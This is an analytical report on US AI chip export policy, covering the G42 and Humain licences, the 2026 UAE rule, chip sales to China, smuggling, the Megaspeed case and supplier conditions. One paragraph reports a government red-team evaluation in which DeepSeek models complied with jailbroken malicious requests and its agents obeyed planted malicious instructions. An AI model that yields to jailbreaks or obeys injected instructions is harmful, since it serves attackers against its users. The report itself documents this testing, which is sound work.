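Just before the visit, Commerce had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chips for countries like the UAE. But the 2023 licence requirement remained, and G42 received no approval for months. Officials were weighing whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. In October, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments, Commerce approved exports to the country only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor noted that G42 had few security improvements left to offer because its protocols already met industry standards.

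On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not list the requirements but said that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that some details were still undecided. Just Security reports that Commerce also withheld approval until it had pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

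Thirty-five thousand chips are enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the planned campus would need about 1.75 million, so the United States had released only a small part of what the UAE wanted and could still withhold the rest.

### The assurance compute framework

In February 2026, while it waited for delivery, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" what it called an assurance compute framework. American officials could use a shared display, the "common operating picture", to see where G42's US chips are, who controls them, and whether their users are authorised. G42 would use cryptography to track the work done on the chips and would verify the end users.

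G42 would keep the chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a secured part of its data centres with staff screening, access controls and constant logging. Semafor reports that G42 also monitors for jumps in computing activity that could mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. This monitoring would reveal a large training run but would not show what safety practices the developer follows.

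Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also called it voluntary, so G42 could not lose a licence for failing to build it unless BIS later made building it a condition of the licence.

It is unclear how much of the framework exists. The UAE Embassy describes it in the present tense, with every workload tracked in real time, but also calls it a pilot. The State Department claimed less in an April 2026 statement about a March meeting. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The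 department's account is probably more accurate, because it supports the deal and had little reason to understate G42's progress.

Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is helping to write the standards the United States will use to judge it. Companies also help write most of the corporate safety frameworks they are judged by, but G42's next chip order may depend on that judgment.

The first Nvidia chips under the new licences reached the UAE by May 2026. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced a "first batch" but did not say how many chips it contained.

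### The July 2026 rule

Two months later, the United States removed the licence requirement for G42. BIS released the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), on 10 July. BIS took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and put it into A:5, the group for its closest export-control partners.

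Exporters normally need no licence to send AI chips to an A:5 country, except for restricted companies. For the UAE, BIS kept the licence requirement but exempted the recipients on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight US companies and their subsidiaries, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

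The recipient and every end user must be on the list, so if G42 passed a server on to an unlisted bank in Dubai, the transfer would still need a licence. MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Senate Democrats say Sheikh Tahnoon owns and controls, is not on the list. BIS says it intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably.

BIS does not explain why it chose these eight American companies. Others can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision depends on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". BIS attaches this test to a related exemption for other sensitive goods, but Mondaq's summary of the rule also applies it to chips. In an export rule, "compliance" most naturally means compliance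 with export law.

A developer's safety record therefore does not appear to affect the decision. xAI can receive chips in the UAE without a licence, despite its F in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, which got the highest grade, is not on the list, but it may not have asked to be.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the July upgrade by citing the military partnership between the United States and the UAE, Emirati support in the American war against Iran, and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American infrastructure. The UAE thus gave largely military help and money in return for the upgrade. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

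The rule also weakened the earlier bargain, because the licence conditions of November 2025 do not apply to chips that need no licence. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejects the suggestion that security will suffer. "We are still going to implement what we designed", he said, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. He may well mean it, but for new chips BIS must now rely much more on G42's promises and its agreement with Microsoft.

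Just Security also warned that the rule had lifted the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits were in the licences. The November 2026 rule on data centres appears to have partly closed this gap. The July approvals do not override controls based on end use or end user. A seller should therefore still need a licence if it knows that G42 will exceed the November limit on access for restricted companies.

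### Would G42 have to become American?

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for renewed approval. The regulation itself does not include this condition. Under its terms, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming a US company would not by itself extend the approval.

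BIS did not define a US company. American export lawyers told the business news outlet EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such a clause. Becoming a US company might mean registering in a US state, selling a majority stake to Americans, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly US-owned. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a majority sale. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and was keeping its options under review.

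Registering in Delaware would be easy for G42 and change little. Majority American ownership would give US courts and regulators much more power over the company, but it would make one of its main products less appealing. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and industries that want to keep legal control of their data. An American G42 would fall under the Cloud Act, the kind of law the UAE had tried to escape. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the pitch.

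The deadline lets the United States renegotiate the deal if chips are diverted, or ask for more investment. But the UAE has leverage too. It is a large investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the private-equity firm Silver Lake, both G42 shareholders, also have influence in Washington and want G42 to keep receiving chips.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, received its licence on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips and with the same security and reporting requirements. Humain had spoken of buying 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security reports that at least some of the first chips arrived in December 2025 and that some Saudi government services were reportedly using them.

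The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences, and BIS can attach conditions to them. On paper, the United States therefore has more control over Humain than over G42, although Humain has made far fewer public changes. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to ask for the same status as the UAE.

### What each condition asked

| Condition | What it asked | Concern | Evidence of compliance |
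|---|---|---|---|
| Break with China, 2023–24 | Drop Chinese suppliers and sell Chinese stakes | Security, ownership | Gallagher welcomed the sale; Senate Banking Democrats cite a report that the China fund stayed in Abu Dhabi |
| Agreement with Microsoft, 2024 | Meet standards on cybersecurity, exports, data and responsible AI | Security, some model safety | Statements by G42, Microsoft and the UAE |
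| Emirati investment, from 2025 | Match AI spending in the UAE with spending in the US | Investment | BIS says the UAE reaffirmed the promise, without giving amounts spent |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Meet security and reporting requirements | Security | Commerce promised monitoring; the State Department called G42's secure environment operational |
| Assurance compute framework, 2026 | Show US officials where chips are and who uses them (voluntary) | Security | The State Department said in April that the shared display was still being explored |
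| US-company clause, due April 2027 | Become a US company or apply again | Ownership | Reported talks, no announced deal |

Much of the evidence in the last column comes from parties that want the deals to succeed. It may be true, but outsiders have little to check it against.

### Has G42 become a safe customer?

American officials have some grounds for trusting the UAE. BIS keeps an export control officer there and says it works closely with the local authorities against illicit procurement. Helberg testified that the UAE has worked to address US concerns about transactions involving China. The Emirati embassy points to GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing that has made classified chips for the US military for over 15 years.

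Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, sees the licences as a repeatable model that would lead developing countries to choose American technology, with American security rules attached, over Chinese alternatives. This was a stronger argument for the 2025 licences than for the July rule, which dropped many of those rules.

Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised the risk of diversion in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary. She wrote that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside all the multilateral export-control regimes, in which governments coordinate their restrictions, and that it has a history as a hub for illicit shipments to China and elsewhere in the Middle East. She also cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled Commerce staff who warned about the risk, and a Wall Street Journal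 report that, according to intercepted communications, China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology.

Two House Democrats wrote in a letter that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the UAE had fully cut off technology cooperation with China, and they asked what Emirati conduct had changed (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

None of this proves that a chip sold to G42 under the new licences has reached China. But the first of those chips arrived only in spring 2026, so G42 has had little time to show what it would do with large numbers of them. The warnings are mostly about opportunity and past conduct, which regulators have to rely on before chips are delivered. Removing the licence requirement so soon after the first shipment looks hard to justify on security grounds.

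Senate Banking Democrats point out that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as a tool for the Emirati government to spy on its users. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that Sheikh Tahnoon got the nickname "Spy Sheikh" for overseeing cyberespionage against dissidents abroad. The tracking system would not prevent domestic repression, because it is meant to catch unauthorised users, and the Emirati government is an authorised one. The responsible-AI standards in the Microsoft agreement might restrain G42 itself, but Microsoft would have to enforce them against a company whose chairman runs the country's national security.

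Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf with drones and missiles in 2026 and threatened the new campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. Supply conditions can do little about such attacks, except perhaps limit how many chips go to one place.

*Conflicts of interest.* In January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and Peng Xiao joined the World Liberty board. Drawing mainly on press reports, Senate Banking Democrats list ten later policy decisions that favoured the UAE, including the November licence, and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.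 The White House denies any conflict, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the defence that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage.

The payments preceded the favours, but that doesn't prove an exchange. Commerce passed G42 over in October and licensed it only in November, ten months after the investment, which would be odd if Sheikh Tahnoon had simply bought the chips, but reports that officials resisted the sale could explain the delay. The administration also had an openly stated motive in July, the war with Iran.

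Even if nothing improper happened, the case sets an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to use chips to improve a developer's conduct. G42 worked on security measures for more than two years and received a licence for 35,000 chips. It then got licence-free access within months of a war in which its government supported the United States. A Saudi or Israeli official might reasonably conclude that the United States values military support and investment more than another security audit.

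## Does withholding chips from Chinese developers work?

The United States bargained with G42, but since 2022 it has mostly refused to let Chinese developers buy the best AI chips. In 2025 it began to allow some sales of weaker or older chips, with conditions.

Whether withholding chips works depends on the aim. American officials mainly want to keep Chinese models and the Chinese armed forces behind America's. A supplier worried about weak governance would want Chinese developers to build less dangerous systems or to take more care with the ones they build. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether withholding chips achieves the first aim, but very little on whether it achieves the second.

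### What each side claims

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling chips to Chinese developers. He argues that a Chinese developer that buys American chips comes to depend on American technology. He says that if the United States blocks the sale, the developer's money goes to a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei, which can use it to develop better chips and eventually sell them abroad. In remarks he prepared for Congress in December 2026, Huang wrote that the United States cannot "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He accepts some national security limits on what Nvidia may sell.

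President Trump agrees with him about the less advanced chips. In November 2026 Trump called selling them "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial research firm, described the strategy more bluntly, comparing Nvidia to a drug dealer who wants to hook China and then have power over it.

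Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years. In his view, American chips would give Chinese developers a big boost during those years without changing that outcome. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also think a shortage of compute is what holds Chinese developers back. If they are right, every chip the United States sells to those developers eases that shortage.

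Politicians in both parties want tighter controls, mostly for military reasons. Democratic senators objected that Nvidia's H200 chips could help China's armed forces, cyberattacks and manufacturing, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

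Secretary of State Marco Rubio also supports tight controls, but his June 2026 testimony to the Senate was about the machines that make chips. The United States could refuse China those machines and still sell it chips. If Huawei can't get the machines, it can't build enough chips to fill extra orders from Chinese developers, so those orders won't help it much. Huang's worry that withholding chips strengthens Huawei is therefore more serious if Huawei can get the machines despite the controls.

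Both Huang and Amodei have commercial interests in this question. Nvidia wants to sell to China, a market that Huang put at $50 billion. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of chips itself. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make either of them wrong.

Huang also made a good argument against his own position. When a CNN interviewer asked him in July 2025 whether American chips would strengthen the Chinese military, he said the military would not build on them because the United States could limit the supply at any time, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Chinese developers and the officials who tell them what to buy can see the same risk. China has more reason to avoid dependence the more openly Americans describe it as a source of power.

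### Selling on conditions

The first conditional sale involved the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay below the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, about a seventh of the H200's, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it is more useful for running models than for training them. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and changed its mind in July. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences.

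A share of revenue is an odd condition if the worry is security, because it does not control who gets the chips or what they do with them, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. The deal also failed to bring Nvidia's business in China back quickly. In October 2025, two months later, Huang said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

The second attempt, with the H200, offered a much better chip and attached more conditions. Trump announced in December 2025 that he had reached an agreement with President Xi Jinping that would give the US government 25 per cent of sales. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications and began to review them case by case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The newspaper puts the H200 about 18 months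 behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off limits.

Apart from the payment, the policy had five main conditions:

- The United States must have an adequate supply of the chip.
- China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy.
- An independent laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must check its own customers.
- Nobody may use the chips for military purposes.

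Under the cap, if American customers bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 200,000. If only H200s count towards the cap, it will tighten as American companies move to newer chips and buy fewer H200s. The first two conditions protect American buyers, and the other three address diversion and military use. None of the five requires a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

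Beijing did more than BIS to limit H200 sales. In January, The Information, as relayed by Deccan Chronicle, reported that Chinese officials had told some technology companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Officials had earlier considered making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. In July 2026 a US official described deliveries as minimal. Nvidia told American regulators in August that it had licences to ship some H200 products but that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

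In November 2026, during the eleven days when Huang was out of office, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips to China, including the H200, although the US government had approved them.

So few chips arrived under the H200 policy that it neither showed that sales create dependence, as the sellers had hoped, nor produced the boost that opponents had warned about. But the episode exposes a gap in the sellers' plan, because a supplier cannot make customers dependent if their government won't let them buy.

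The opponents also have to explain why China would turn down H200s if it is desperately short of compute. Beijing may have put its chip industry ahead of the immediate needs of its developers, who might well have bought more if the choice had been theirs. The developers also had other ways of getting American chips, including some better than the H200, so the refusal would have hurt them less.

Huang could answer that the sales came too late, because China had decided after the American controls of 2022 not to rely on American chips, and an offer three years later could not change that. This is probably partly right, but China had subsidised chipmaking for years before 2022, so the controls can't be its only reason for wanting its own chips. And if Huang is right that China no longer trusts American supply, the case for selling now is weaker, since Chinese developers would use the chips while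 their government continued to replace them.

### Smuggling

Withholding chips works only to the extent that they stay out of China, and smugglers bring in many. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales. The middle estimate is four times the number of chips the United States later licensed G42 to buy, although G42's were much newer and more powerful.

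Criminal cases give a minimum for the amount of smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026) says that under the Trump administration prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. In another case, police arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. A rise in prosecutions could mean that enforcement is improving or that smuggling is growing.

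In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that November he said Nvidia had sampled data centres around the world and found none. On 1 December 2026 he spent nearly twelve hours answering questions from two House committees behind closed doors. The Republican majority's summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), says he no longer denied smuggling but would not say whether he stood by his earlier statements. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had acknowledged that American chips had been diverted but had not specifically mentioned Nvidia's.

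Two days later he was clearer, telling the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Refusing to supply a developer still has some effect when chips can be smuggled. A developer that buys on the black market probably pays more, waits longer and gets no support from the manufacturer. It may also struggle to assemble the thousands of matching chips it needs for one large cluster. But smuggled chips come with no conditions, which makes them the worst form of supply for a supplier that wants to influence how a developer behaves.

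### The Megaspeed case

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia, of helping Nvidia's chips reach Chinese users, which Megaspeed denies. Its total assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore company records described in HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO After Affair Raises Security Concerns*.

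The US Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over what had become a criminal investigation. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang when they published the timeline.

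The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (they are not related). US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of working for Beijing. China calls the allegation baseless, and NPR says it has not independently verified the reports. Jensen Huang admitted the relationship but told Congress he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. Nobody has shown that she influenced his lobbying for chip sales. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied for him.

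The affair attracted most of the attention, but it says little about where the chips went. On that question the claims have very different standing:

| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China | An October 2025 investigation, described by Tom's Hardware | Allegation; Megaspeed says it complies with the law |
| Its Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision | The New York Times, described by Tom's Hardware | Press report; Nvidia says Commerce let it ship to Megaspeed |
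| Megaspeed did not divert chips to China | Jensen Huang, "to the best of my knowledge" | Testimony to Congress, which he qualified |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | BIS | Official judgement of risk, with no finding that diversion took place |

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can act on a risk before it can prove an offence, which is sensible for goods that are hard to recover. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, a leading AI developer. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it had never redirected restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

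McGuire argues in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that the listing does nothing, because foreign-made chips could still reach Megaspeed unless some other rule covers them. American export law covers products made abroad only in certain cases, chiefly when their makers use American technology in ways that the foreign direct product rule specifies. BIS can extend that rule to a company on the Entity List, but it did not do so for Megaspeed. McGuire may overstate the practical effect, because BIS had begun four days earlier to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where all seven companies are. If that requirement covers the same chips, BIS can still refuse to license them.

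Reports also differ about why Commerce stopped its own inquiry. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times reported that Commerce stopped after the lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the Justice Department asked for the pause. Both accounts could be true. Commerce's own timeline fits the second better, but Commerce has an obvious interest in that version.

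The case also shows that a supplier may learn little by counting its chips. In October 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one". Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to do its own chip census. A census can show whether chips are missing from a data centre on the day of the count, but not who has been using them over the internet, which is the other thing Megaspeed's critics accuse it of allowing. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that even a careful supplier can miss diversion if the customer is clever enough.

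It is still unclear how careful Nvidia was. Huang told the House committees that he did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said the company's general counsel was responsible for export compliance. A chief executive can reasonably delegate such work, but Megaspeed was a controversial customer and he had publicly vouched for it weeks before. Nvidia has now set up an export control committee. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS relies on sellers to question data centres about their customers, so the rule's success depends a good deal on whether that committee can turn down a profitable sale.

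### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent the best American chips in Southeast Asia, apparently without breaking any law, which was simpler than smuggling them. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

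These shares imply very fast growth in rented capacity. If the share of compute abroad rises from a quarter to a third during 2027, the ratio of rented to domestic capacity rises by half, from one-to-three to one-to-two. The estimate also suggests what is at stake in the November rule. If BIS could stop all of this renting, China would lose about a quarter of its compute, including some of its best chips.

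Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. He made the claim on social media based on his own research, so it needs confirmation. If it is true, the companies could have rented the chips legally abroad or used smuggled ones.

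More such capacity is planned. The New York Times reported that A201, a data centre in Malaysia, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. The newspaper expects it to serve a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The company that will run A201 is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm once led by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and now by his sons. The newspaper also alleges that Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales. A data centre of that size would very likely need a licence under the November rule, so A201 will be an early test of how BIS applies the rule.

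Chinese developers have rented American chips, so the years since 2022 are a poor test of whether withholding them works. When a Chinese model does well, its developer may have managed without American chips or may still have had access to them.

A supplier that cares how a Chinese developer behaves might also regret losing the rental market, because conditions would be easiest to enforce where the data-centre operator can still cut the developer off.

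### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Huang predicted that withholding chips would create strong Chinese competitors. The results so far are mixed. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. The United States was then discussing selling the UAE alone 500,000 chips a year that were more powerful than Huawei's. Kessler was defending the controls and had a reason to choose a low number, and Huawei has had more than a year to expand since then. Even so, his estimate suggests that Chinese developers could not have replaced Nvidia with Huawei in 2025.

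DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target date of 2027. That would be a success for the Chinese chip industry, because training a large model demands much more of the hardware than running one. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can hold up the rest. But this is still a plan, and its target date is about five years after the first American controls.

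Other large Chinese technology companies still rely heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have written a lot of code for CUDA, and moving to Huawei means rewriting and retesting much of it. Huang wants to preserve this kind of dependence. It has survived four years of controls, probably in part because Chinese engineers could keep using Nvidia chips that they rented, smuggled or had bought before the rules changed. Huang's figure of zero for Nvidia's market share therefore overstates the loss of influence.

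It also means that refusal has not yet had its full effect. If BIS closes off renting and prosecutors catch more smugglers, Chinese developers will have less reason to keep writing for CUDA and more reason to help Huawei improve its software. They would have less compute in the short run but might need American chips less in the long run. Amodei's argument therefore deserves more weight if the most dangerous systems are likely to appear within a few years, and Huang's deserves more if the contest is likely to last decades.

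Chinese developers' models have become much better. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and observers saw it as a major step towards closing the gap between models that anyone can download and the leading private ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was also much cheaper to use. If withholding chips was supposed to keep Chinese developers far behind, K3 counts against it. But if DePue is right that Moonshot used Blackwell chips, K3 is evidence that the controls leaked. It would also show what a Chinese developer can do with American hardware, which supports the opponents' claim that such hardware is worth denying.

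Chinese models would very likely have been somewhat better if the United States had sold chips freely since 2022, because more compute generally helps and Chinese developers' purchases of smuggled chips suggest they needed more. But nobody can observe how good those models would have been, so estimates of how much the controls slowed China down are largely guesswork.

### Has chip policy made Chinese developers safer?

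The Chinese developers have weak safety records according to the AI Safety Index, but they are not the only ones. The Index did not rate Moonshot, which has one of the strongest Chinese models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek and American models for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in the material that agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, were working on. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey those instructions.

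CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so other researchers can repeat the tests. A greater limitation is that DeepSeek has released newer models since then. The tests also don't show whether DeepSeek tested for these weaknesses and released the model anyway, or never tested for them. A supplier would want different conditions for a developer that made a bad decision than for one that lacked a testing procedure.

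Zhipu, now called Z.ai, comes closest to a test of whether chip policy affects safety practice. It joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. By the summer of 2026 Zhipu still had not published a framework.

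The comparison with Mistral makes it doubtful that the listing removed Zhipu's reason to keep its promise. Mistral signed the same commitments and has no difficulty buying American chips, yet its safety framework got an F, slightly worse than Zhipu's D-. Zhipu's safety promise also did not protect it from being listed. BIS acted because of alleged military ties, and a better framework would presumably not have changed its decision.

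Neither withholding chips nor selling them in 2025 and 2026 gave Chinese developers a reason to improve their safety practices. A company that hired outside testers or gave a committee the power to stop a release would still have faced a presumption of denial. If the Future of Life Institute is right that Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, the Chinese government has influenced their safety practices more than the US government has.

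Chip policy may still have had side effects. A developer short of compute has to divide it among training its next model, serving customers and testing for dangers, and testing is the easiest to put off. Scarcity may also encourage companies to publish their model weights, because people who download a model run it on their own chips. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot take them back. Both effects are plausible, but companies also do these things for other reasons. Meta and Mistral have published weights without facing export controls, and many American developers with far more compute have cut testing short to meet a release date.

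## What do private suppliers ask of AI developers?

A private supplier has more freedom than BIS. A cloud company or data-centre owner can set any lawful condition that the customer accepts, without first finding a threat to national security. In 2026 the heads of two large suppliers, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, said they would cut off a developer with dangerous AI, but neither explained how he would decide whether an AI was dangerous. The checks that suppliers are known to make mostly cover who the customer is and whether it uses the service lawfully.

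### The Colossus lease

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built it to train Grok, and SpaceX had since bought xAI. Anthropic needed the capacity for its paying users and raised their usage limits the same day.

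Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price in a filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the deal also covered part of Colossus II, the newer data centre where SpaceX trains Grok.

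On 28 May, Musk described a different term, writing on X that SpaceX had agreed to lease Colossus to Anthropic for only 180 days, with 90 days' notice after that, and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", as The Standard reported. SpaceX had not mentioned 180 days in its filing. On those terms, the firm commitment was worth at most $7.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

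SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant.

A short notice period lets a supplier that worries about a customer's conduct leave without proving that the customer did anything wrong. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, that either party could end the agreements "without adverse contractual consequences". But SpaceX could also use this right for reasons unrelated to safety. Musk said he might want the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

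The two companies later enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave. Anthropic disclosed in October that it would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Because the notice period is 90 days, SpaceX can't ordinarily withdraw before April 2027. If the contract contains a separate right to take the chips back over safety, it would give SpaceX a power that it otherwise lacks for now.

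### Musk's safety condition

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes two posts Musk wrote after Anthropic announced the deal. In the first, he wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps" to make sure their AI was good for humanity. In the second, he added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

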